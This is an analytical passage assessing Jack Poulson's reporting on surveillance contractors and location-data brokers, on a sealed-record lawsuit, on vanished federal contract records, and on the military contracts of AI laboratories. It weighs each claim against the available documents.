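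He also took a satellite photograph of the aircraft carrier Eisenhower off Crete, found one phone at the ship's position, and traced the phone back to Norfolk, Virginia, where the docked carrier was covered in phone signals. He similarly tracked Russian troops massing near Ukraine back to a base at Yurga in Siberia. None of the demonstrations The Intercept describes matched a Twitter account to a phone, although this was the main benefit of the proposed partnership.

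Anomaly Six said it could track roughly 3 billion devices in real time. (The article equates this with a fifth of the world's population, but it is closer to two-fifths.) The company also claimed 2.5 trillion location points a year, with 30 to 60 points per device per day. These figures imply a much smaller number of phones on an average day:

$$\frac{2.5\times10^{12}}{365\times 30}\approx 230\ \text{million}$$

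At 60 points per device, the result is about 114 million devices. By its own numbers, Anomaly Six saw between 4 and 8 percent of its 3 billion devices on a given day, without their owners' knowledge. The 3 billion figure probably includes every device that has ever appeared in its data.

The Intercept could not corroborate the company's claims. Two outside researchers, Zach Edwards and Will Strafach, found them plausible but warned that firms in this business exaggerate. The recordings are good evidence of what Anomaly Six told a potential customer but weaker evidence that the product works as shown, because a salesman chooses his examples. A phone tracked to the CIA may also belong to a contractor or a guest rather than an employee.

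Anomaly Six's co-founder Brendan Huff replied that it was a veteran-owned business that "understands the law". In 2022, no US law stopped brokers from reselling location data from apps. Zignal said that it had seen a demonstration but had no relationship with Anomaly Six and had never added its data to any product. The anonymous source also accused Zignal of hiding military uses of the firehose from Twitter, whose terms prohibited surveillance, and Zignal answered that it followed its data partners' guidelines. By then Zignal had received about $4 million as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, partly for collecting publicly available information for Project Maven.

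Anomaly Six has had customers in the US government. US Special Operations Command paid it $590,000 in September 2020 for a year's access to its "commercial telemetry feed", as Motherboard first reported. Under a later Air Force contract worth nearly $6 million, the company helps a Pentagon team investigate "Havana syndrome", the unexplained symptoms reported by American intelligence officers and diplomats. The Intercept's *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies Hired to Investigate* (2026) relied on a FOIA release that the Air Force had mostly blacked out, and neither the Air Force nor the company commented. Representative Pat Harrigan has taken up the danger that Clark joked about. He told the Financial Times for *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* that he was proposing a ban on selling government employees' data.

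### Two Six, Flashpoint and the argument about disinformation

Clark told Zignal that phone tracking could help with "counter-messaging" by disproving Russia's claim that its troops were on a local exercise. Poulson is suspicious of this kind of language. In his Racket News interview, he argued that fighting disinformation, like fighting human trafficking, has become a main public justification for tools that special forces adopted during the war on terror. Those forces had always watched populations, recruited informants and spread propaganda. He said they can now present the same "offensive infrastructure as defensive".

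Poulson's main example is Two Six Technologies. *Mai Tais, More Eyes, and Mercenaries* (Poulson, 2023), the first article in his newsletter, traced the company's Pulse platform to Afghanistan. The article credits its revelations to Tech Inquiry, so the nonprofit and the newsletter were not yet clearly separate. In 2010 the Pentagon's DARPA began a program called More Eyes to gather information from ordinary Afghans. One pilot, with a local radio station, collected over 12,000 text messages. In another, which the Army ran as a psychological operation, contractors working with an Army brigade broadcast a phone number and questions such as "what is the biggest threat to your village?" from eight sites near the Pakistani border.

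Ryan Paterson, a DARPA official who co-wrote a report on More Eyes, recommended in September 2011 that DARPA hand the program to an organization able to use it. Two months later he left for IST Research, which he had founded in 2008, and the company then offered to continue the work. IST became part of Two Six. Paterson did not respond to Poulson.

Two Six advertised its work as countering disinformation. Poulson obtained the contracts through FOIA requests and found that the military called the work "Tactical Information Warfare". A contract with the Army's 1st Special Forces Command centered on Pulse, and IST had sold special forces "mobile geolocation data" through a related product. Poulson says the work also includes monitoring social media and building networks of informants by mass text message. Elizabeth Kimber, who had run the CIA's spying operations, became a vice president of Two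 Six, and Mike McConnell, a former NSA director, sits on its board. Intelligence contractors commonly hire former officials, and these appointments reveal little about any one contract.

The contract wording strongly supports a narrow version of Poulson's argument, that the public description left out half of what the customer was buying. Premise Data's sales slides, which The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, similarly offered to help the military with both "Information Operations" and intelligence collection. It is much harder to show that countering disinformation is only a pretext. Russia's claim about exercises was false, and tracking its troops would have been a legitimate way to show that. "Information warfare" can also include exposing an enemy's lies, and a contract title does not show which messages anyone sent or whether they were true. Poulson's interview includes no replies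 from the companies. His claim about the whole industry is also too broad, since Anomaly Six defended itself by appealing to American interests and Clearview AI sells its face searches mainly as a way to identify suspects.

Two Six's subcontractors included Flashpoint, which monitors online forums and chatrooms. Posts on Flashpoint's website described watching "anti-pollution" protesters for corporate clients. The company removed at least two of these posts after Poulson's article appeared, but he had saved copies and linked to those instead. The posts are some of the best evidence in the article because they are the company's own account of its business. They do not establish that Flashpoint watched American protesters for the special forces, who were a different customer.

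The article is weakest on Creative Radicals, the other subcontractor. Three of its leaders had also led Tier 1 Group, which reportedly trained Saudi operatives who later killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Poulson put this in the subtitle. Todd Huffman, who had worked on More Eyes, did not dispute the facts but objected to connecting the killing with the information-warfare network. Poulson added the objection in January 2024, after learning that Poulson's original request for comment had gone to the wrong address. Huffman was right to object, because the shared executives connect the two companies but have no bearing on what Pulse does.

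### Trident Spectre and undercover reporting

Babel Street, an older rival of Anomaly Six, sells phone tracking as Locate X and social-media monitoring as Babel X. In 2018 it sued Anomaly Six's founders, both former employees, accusing them of setting out to copy Locate X. Poulson saw both companies at Trident Spectre, a Navy special-warfare exercise that matches technology vendors with military users. In September 2023 he attended its only unclassified meeting, at a museum in Norfolk, where a Babel Street employee asked how to request SEAL Team 6, the Navy's elite counterterrorism unit, as a partner. Poulson published a list of 188 industry attendees in his newsletter, which also included Outlogic.

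One demonstration covered an earlier experiment to catch ships that falsify or switch off their location beacons. The plan was to compare beacon positions with phone locations from advertising data. If a phone had been traveling with a ship and the two positions suddenly diverged in mid-ocean, the beacon was probably reporting a false position. Organizers called such combinations of data "Reese's Pieces", after the chocolate and peanut-butter candy. Procurement records would hardly ever show a use this specific. The attendance list is less informative than the demonstration, since a company can attend a trade event without selling anything there.

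Poulson told Racket that he attends surveillance-industry conferences discreetly "when necessary". He has also posed as a customer so that a federal law-enforcement contractor would pitch him its methods for watching chatrooms. In its code, the Society of Professional Journalists advises against undercover methods unless open ones will not yield information vital to the public. Poulson has a good case under that test, because Anomaly Six's website did not explain what the company did and most of the firms he writes about ignore his questions. The deception is also fairly mild, because companies willingly give sales pitches to strangers they hope will pay.

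Going undercover to expose a company for infiltrating chatrooms is somewhat awkward, although Poulson was investigating a government supplier's product that is used on private people who may have done nothing wrong. The more practical problem is that a fake customer hears the same boasts as a real one, so Poulson's undercover work is most useful when he can check it against contracts or documents.

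Leaks carry risks. The source of the Anomaly Six recordings objected to the company's plans and chose what to hand over. In 2023, Poulson was surprised to learn that China's Ministry of State Security had cited the investigation in a report on American surveillance, though he told Racket that he was comfortable with this. The article gave a rival useful material for propaganda, but the location data was already for sale, and American officials could hardly fix that weakness without knowing about it.

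### Premise Data and the sealed record

A leaked document also led to a lawsuit against Poulson and Tech Inquiry. Premise Data pays people around the world for small tasks, such as photographing a place or answering a survey. It received $200,000 for software under the Alion contract, in addition to its DEMOS payment. In September 2023 Poulson's newsletter reported that Premise's chief executive, Maury Blackman, had been arrested in 2021. Prosecutors had not pursued charges, and a court had sealed the records in February 2022. Blackman resigned in December 2023 and sued for $25 million in October 2024, arguing that he had lost his job because of the story, according to Gazetteer SF's *A former tech CEO is on a crusade to get the record*.

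California law prohibits spreading sealed arrest records. According to the First Amendment Coalition, San Francisco's city attorney wrote to Poulson and Substack, the newsletter's host, three times in the fall of 2024 to demand that they take the material down. But the city's police had released the report to a lawyer through a public-records portal, without restriction, and a confidential source then sent it to Poulson. He said he did not know the report was sealed, and the police confirmed details to him without mentioning that it was (Gougherty, 2026, *California court protects journalist’s reporting on sealed arrest record in Substack case*).

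The trial court threw out the suit in February 2025 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Throws Out Lawsuit Over Journalist's Publication of Information About Sealed Arrest* (2025)). It relied on California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets judges dismiss cases over protected speech early unless the plaintiff can show a probability of winning. The California Court of Appeal affirmed the ruling on September 29, 2026, in *Blackman v. Substack* (2026). It applied a 1989 Supreme Court rule that a state cannot punish someone for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public significance, except to serve "a state interest of the highest order".

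Poulson met each condition. He had obtained the report lawfully, its contents matched the police record, and the arrest was of public significance because Blackman held a security clearance and ran a company with government contracts. Public significance is the most debatable condition, since the arrest had nothing to do with how Premise gathers data. After the trial ruling, EFF, a digital-rights group that supported Poulson, noted that a related Supreme Court precedent, *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, protects journalists even when someone else obtained the information illegally.

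The appeals court also found Substack and Tech Inquiry immune under Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for other people's content. In effect, it treated Poulson's posts as separate from the nonprofit he runs. It upheld the award of legal fees, which Substack's *A CEO tried to bully a journalist into silence. He failed* (2026) puts at $240,000. Press coverage of the ruling through mid-October 2026 mentions no further appeal.

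The *Blackman* decision left the sealing law in place and did not unseal the records. It would also give little protection to a reporter who bribed a clerk for a sealed file. In a separate federal challenge, the First Amendment Coalition and the legal scholar Eugene Volokh had already won a preliminary injunction allowing people to publish sealed arrest information obtained from records requests or other open sources (Courthouse News). That case settled in June 2026, and the coalition is asking the legislature to repeal the ban on publication.

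### Clearview AI

Poulson used neither leaks nor a disguise to investigate Clearview AI, which compares a photograph of a face with billions of pictures it has copied from the internet. *Green Berets are now using Clearview AI's facial recognition*, published in his newsletter in June 2025, reported that the Army's 1st Special Forces Command had bought five licenses that March. The command, which also used Pulse, paid $75,000 for a year. The purchase notice required 98 percent accuracy over 50 billion images, but the 98 percent figure is not a test result.

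An Army military-police battalion had already committed $67,200 to the product between 2020 and 2023, and Clearview received a $150,000 subaward in December 2024 under an Army intelligence contract held by BAE Systems. According to the article, the Army's special operations command includes two psychological-operations groups, and Ukraine had used Clearview to send Russian mothers pictures of their dead sons. Nothing in the purchase records suggests that American soldiers planned anything similar. Clearview and the command did not comment.

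Four days later, Poulson reported that the Border Patrol's Spokane and Yuma sectors had signed the agency's first direct contracts with Clearview, each for a year. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* independently found both orders in federal records, and also found that Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, had extended Clearview to its National Targeting Center and Border Patrol intelligence units in February 2026. The Spokane and Yuma orders were much smaller than the $9.2 million contract that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed in September 2025, which is listed in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*.

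In March 2026, after its initial one-year purchase, the Special Forces command bought five more Clearview licenses for $78,750, 5 percent more than before. This time it bought them through a reseller, Octaris Technologies, whose chief executive had been an intelligence officer with SEAL Team 6. Poulson's *CIA-linked private intel firm resold Clearview AI licenses to U.S. Special Forces* quotes the Army's reason for limiting competition as needing Clearview to "identify high-value targets" with enough accuracy. This is the clearest official statement of purpose in his Clearview reporting, and it refers to people the military may want to capture or kill. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem* reports that the award could eventually be worth $339,415.

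## Removed contract records and the AI laboratories' military contracts, 2024 to 2026

On October 26, 2024, Poulson reported in his newsletter that the government had erased the public record of Pavement, ECS Federal's $142 million Project Maven contract. The record of a related $52.25 million ECS contract, for work on the Army's Secure Unclassified Network, had also disappeared. Tech Inquiry had described both contracts three years earlier in *Easy as PAI*.

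A deleted record leaves no visible gap, so people can notice the deletion only by comparing the official database with an older copy. Tech Inquiry had kept such a copy in its own database, and Poulson published the two contract numbers (W911QX20C0019 and W911QX19F0086) so that readers could look them up there. The copies are good evidence that the records were once public and of what they contained, but they do not show who removed the records or exactly when.

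Ten days after Poulson asked for comment, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense cited two provisions of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing. The first, according to Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, was FAR 4.606(c), which lists eleven kinds of contract action that agencies can withhold from FPDS, and so from USASpending. The fifth kind covers information that "would compromise national security", and the sixth covers classified information. The second provision, FAR 4.606(d), exempts "Agencies not subject to the FAR".

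The office would not say which exempt agency it meant or whether it was relying on the national-security items in the first list. The newsletter's subtitle says the official cited "national security carve-outs", which is probably what the official meant but goes further than the answer Poulson got.

The second citation is more puzzling, because the Army follows the FAR. Poulson gave the CIA as an example of an agency that does not, and noted that its chief technology officer, Nand Mulchandani, had held the same job at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when it led Maven. Mulchandani's career does not show that the CIA had any part in these contracts. Another possibility is that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's targeting work in January 2023, wanted the older records treated like its own, but that is also a guess.

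There is a reasonable case for withholding such records, but it is much weaker for those that have been public for years. Poulson worked out from subaward descriptions that Maven was moving to Amazon's classified cloud, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same. But by 2024 Tech Inquiry had published the details, the Pentagon's inspector general had named Pavement, and any interested government could have saved a copy of the records. ECS advertises its eight years as Maven's main AI integrator. FAS's *Intel Agencies to Withhold Contract Info from Public Database* pointed out that when intelligence agencies withheld unclassified contract data for fiscal 2007 and 2008, the change did not apply to earlier years.

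Deleting the whole record also hides more than necessary. Joseph Cox made this complaint at Vice about earlier removals from FPDS. Some of those removals probably protected people whose phone numbers had ended up in a listing, but officials took down the entire listing instead of just the number. With Pavement, removing the descriptions but leaving the vendor and the amount would have met most of the security concern.

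### Other Transaction Agreements and the end of FPDS

Pavement was an ordinary contract under the FAR. Much of the Pentagon's newer AI work uses Other Transaction Agreements (OTAs), which have a different transparency problem.

OTAs fall outside the normal purchasing rules, so Pentagon officials can write the terms for each prototype deal instead of using the government's standard ones, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. This flexibility suits AI contracts, where the product may not exist yet and the seller may have no experience of federal contracting. NASA used OTAs during the space race to buy parts from small suppliers. A 2016 defense law allowed the Pentagon to extend them from prototypes to large-scale production.

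USASpending leaves out OTAs because the law requires agencies to report "federal awards" to the site and does not list OTAs among them, according to BillSponsor's *Stop Secret Spending Act of 2025*. In 2023, GAO found over $40 billion in unreported OTAs across the government, more than $10 billion of it apparently related to COVID-19. Rep. Goodlander's office cites a later GAO figure of $77.5 billion in Defense Department spending that was missing from USASpending between fiscal 2021 and 2025, and attributes this partly to OTAs.

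FPDS did publish OTAs, so it was the main place for the public to look up agreements such as Microsoft's for the Army's augmented-reality goggles. Poulson has put the military AI contracts disclosed there at more than $100 billion. He probably counted contract ceilings, since the GAO figure for the Pentagon's unreported spending of every kind is lower.

On January 27, 2025, Poulson noticed that OTAs from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) would no longer open on FPDS. Two help-desk representatives told him the change was intentional. He could still see the records if he signed in through Login.gov, which required giving his name and address and accepting that the government might monitor his browsing. Poulson (2025) reported this the same day in *The U.S. Government silently disabled anonymous public access to billions of dollars*. Anonymous access was back the next morning.

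The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FPDS, did not explain. It may have reversed a planned change after the article, or the help desk may have mistaken a fault for a policy. Poulson also asked GSA why USASpending excluded OTAs, but the Treasury runs that site and Congress wrote the definition.

A year later GSA deliberately closed the public search. GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) told users to search on SAM.gov instead, which requires an account. It directed people who did not want an account to USASpending but did not mention that they would find no OTAs there.

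Reporters objected to the new site's quality as well as its login. 404 Media's *The Government Just Made it Harder to See What Spy Tech it Buys* said that SAM.gov made it demonstrably harder to get reliable information on what agencies were spending. A search for "Clearview AI" on FPDS would bring up both the company's own contracts and resellers' contracts that named it in the description. Dave Maass of EFF told 404 Media, in a passage that beSpacific reprints, that FPDS was the tool many investigative reporters turned to first.

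The change has not made the records secret, and most of them remain available in some form:

- Ordinary contracts are on USASpending, with no account needed.
- OTAs are on SAM.gov. GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov* specifies that any member of the public with an account can search it.
- NASA's awards had not moved to the new search, and GSA pointed users to two older tools for them.
- Bulk data, which Tech Inquiry's database depends on, is moving to a new service that requires a key. Poulson complained of tight new limits on its use. The old feed still worked in March 2026, and GSA's *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov* (2026) announced that August that it would close later in the fiscal year, which ended on September 30.

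GSA lists "deleted contracts" among the new service's features. This feature could make a removal like Pavement's easier to detect, but GSA does not say whether it covers records withdrawn for security reasons.

The president signed the Stop Secret Spending Act, which addresses the missing OTAs, on September 11, 2026, according to FingerLakes1.com's *President signs four bills on spending transparency, disaster taxes and memorials* (2026). Agencies have three years to start reporting OTAs to USASpending automatically, and must explain each year what they are still withholding and why, according to a summary in QuorumCivic's *Congress demands federal agencies reveal hidden spending deals*. The act's sponsors somewhat overstated the secrecy. *Senate Unanimously Passes Lankford, Ernst-led Bipartisan Bill to Stop Secret Spending*, from Sen. Lankford's office, described $25.5 billion in Pentagon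 OTAs over two years as "secret spending deals", although FPDS had carried many such agreements all along. The act would not have kept Pavement public, because Pavement was not an OTA and agencies can still withhold records on security grounds.

### OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command

OpenAI had been working for US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations on computer networks, for five months before Poulson wrote about it in late March 2026. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, he found only one earlier discussion, a LinkedIn post by the procurement-analysis company Procure.FYI. He attributed the lack of attention partly to the rules that keep OTAs off USASpending.

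HigherGov's *HB00012690001*, a commercial site's copy of the contract record, lists the purpose as "AI platform training" and the term as one year from October 16, 2025. The award's product code is in the government's education and training category, so the money most likely paid for teaching staff to use AI tools, not for training a model on military data.

Poulson called the contract OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. He compared it with OpenAI's better-known agreement with CDAO, announced in June 2025:

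| OpenAI's agreement | Obligated amount | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| CDAO, "frontier AI" prototypes | $2 million | $200 million |
| Cyber Command, "AI platform training" | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

The Cyber Command contract is 75 percent larger by money committed, but the CDAO agreement is 57 times larger by ceiling. Comparing the $3.5 million committed to the first with the $200 million ceiling of the second mixes the two measures. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) accurately described the award in its text as worth "up to" $200 million. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* omitted "up to" but reported that OpenAI would receive only $2 million immediately.

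Poulson was right to object to the $200 million figure, but $2 million was only the initial commitment on a project that both sides expected to grow. They amended the agreement on February 27, 2026, a month before his article. "Payout" is also imprecise, because the money may not have been paid yet.

On March 2, 2026, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services. Poulson pointed out that the Cyber Command contract was active at the time. Cyber Command has long shared a commander with the NSA, but it is a military command. Fortune (2026) explained that the command's support for military operations comes under Title 10, the part of US law that generally governs the armed forces. The contract therefore does not contradict OpenAI's statement, though readers would probably not have guessed from it that Cyber Command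 was already a customer.

Poulson's article also mentions that Cyber Command attacked Iranian communications at the start of the war in February 2026. Nothing in the contract record connects OpenAI's training to those attacks.

Poulson reported that two $1 subawards to OpenAI were false. A security researcher had created them to expose a weakness and said he had reported it to the government. Some years earlier, Poulson had found a fake $1 billion subaward from Palantir to itself, which has since disappeared from the database. GAO also told Congress in 2026 that it had found problems with the completeness and accuracy of subaward data. These problems matter because Tech Inquiry's method relies heavily on subawards. There is no sign that false entries affected its main findings, and the inspector general independently confirmed two of the three Maven contracts it had reported. Still, a surprising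 subaward should be treated only as a lead unless other evidence supports it.

### Anthropic's intelligence work and the personnel links

Poulson says that Anthropic has collaborated with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, and that his newsletter was the first to reveal this. His March 2026 article covers the collaboration in one sentence and gives no contract number, amount or description of the work, so "collaborated" could mean anything from a short trial to a system in daily use. The article includes no reply from Anthropic on the point.

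The claim is plausible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the company supports using AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions". Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to accept limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so working with a foreign-intelligence agency would not conflict with them.

Poulson also points to people who have moved between the laboratories, their customers and other contractors. The most significant case is Paul Nakasone, who led both Cyber Command and the NSA until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. OpenAI won its Cyber Command contract 16 months later. The contract record lists the award as openly competed, and no public evidence shows that Nakasone was involved. Even so, it is reasonable to ask about a conflict of interest when a company sells to an organization that one of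 its directors used to run. Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had done anything to mitigate one, and the company did not respond.

He also reported that Anthropic hired Steve Sloss, a former Palantir employee, to pitch its products to US intelligence agencies, "including for military targeting". Companies routinely hire salespeople who know the customer, and the hire is at most evidence of what Anthropic hoped to sell. The targeting claim is more serious, but the article cites no document for it.

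The link to Google is weaker. In March 2024, Poulson reported in *All-Source Intelligence* that the Pentagon's new AI chief, Radha Plumb, was a former Google trust-and-safety executive who had earlier helped guide US special operations. Plumb came to CDAO from other senior Pentagon posts. She left in January 2025, about six months before the office signed its AI agreement with Google, so she was no longer there to influence the award. Her career does show that Google and the Pentagon hire from the same pool of people.

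### What The Intercept's lawsuit revealed

The Intercept published the fullest account of the laboratories' military work, without relying on Tech Inquiry's documents. It sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Its September 2026 article, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, dates all four agreements to July 2025, although the Pentagon had announced OpenAI's in June. Each has a ceiling of $200 million.

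The companies agreed to terms that a contract database would not have shown. They would build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and exchange information with the Pentagon. The military could give them test data, briefings on its missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, they would comment on those plans, report on how their models performed and forecast how the technology would develop. Google was to brief officials on the AI "tactics and techniques" of America's adversaries. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations.

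The companies were also to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection is reasonable, but developers know things about their unreleased models that outsiders do not, and the Pentagon can ask for their forecasts and still seek a second opinion. It is doubtful that it will, given the Brennan Center's finding that the Pentagon sharply cut back its own efforts to test major weapons systems and assess the risk of harm to civilians.

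The laboratories' contracts list autonomous systems, along with intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, as areas where the Pentagon hoped to refine the models. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, argued that the laboratories had declared "red lines" on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". She reads too much into the phrase, because an autonomous system is not necessarily a weapon.

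The government expanded the agreements through amendments and redacted the descriptions of what it had added. Anthropic refused to sign one that would have put its models on classified networks without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California overturned that decision in August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel designation on September 25, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command kept using Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether the models were involved in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren.

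OpenAI signed an amendment for classified networks, dated February 27. It says OpenAI's engineers would work inside the military and could go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Intercept noted that the documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section. But The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, so the difference does not show that OpenAI's deal has more oversight than theirs.

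In the most disputed pages, two documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize how often its models would refuse military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. On the day of the amendment, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the government would let the company build its own safety controls and would not force a model to do a task it refused.

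The drafts may reflect what the Pentagon wanted at some stage, but they do not prove Altman wrong. His assurance covers only what happens after a model refuses, so it would apply less often if the model were trained to refuse less. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and "high-stakes automated decisions". Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment on their contracts.
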